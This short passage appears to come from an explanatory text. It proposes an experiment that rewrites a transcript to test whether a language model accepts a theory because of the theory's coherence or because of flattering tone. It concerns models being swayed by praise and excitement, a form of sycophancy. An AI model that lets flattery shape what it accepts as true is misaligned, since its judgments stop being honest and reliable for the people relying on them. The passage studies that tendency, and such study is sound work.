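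Researchers could separate the effects of coherence and flattery by rewriting the transcript in two ways. One version would keep the claims and their connections but remove the praise and excitement. The other would keep the tone but replace the theory with a list of unconnected claims. If a new model accepted the first version more readily than the second, the theory's coherence would be influencing the model more than the flattery.
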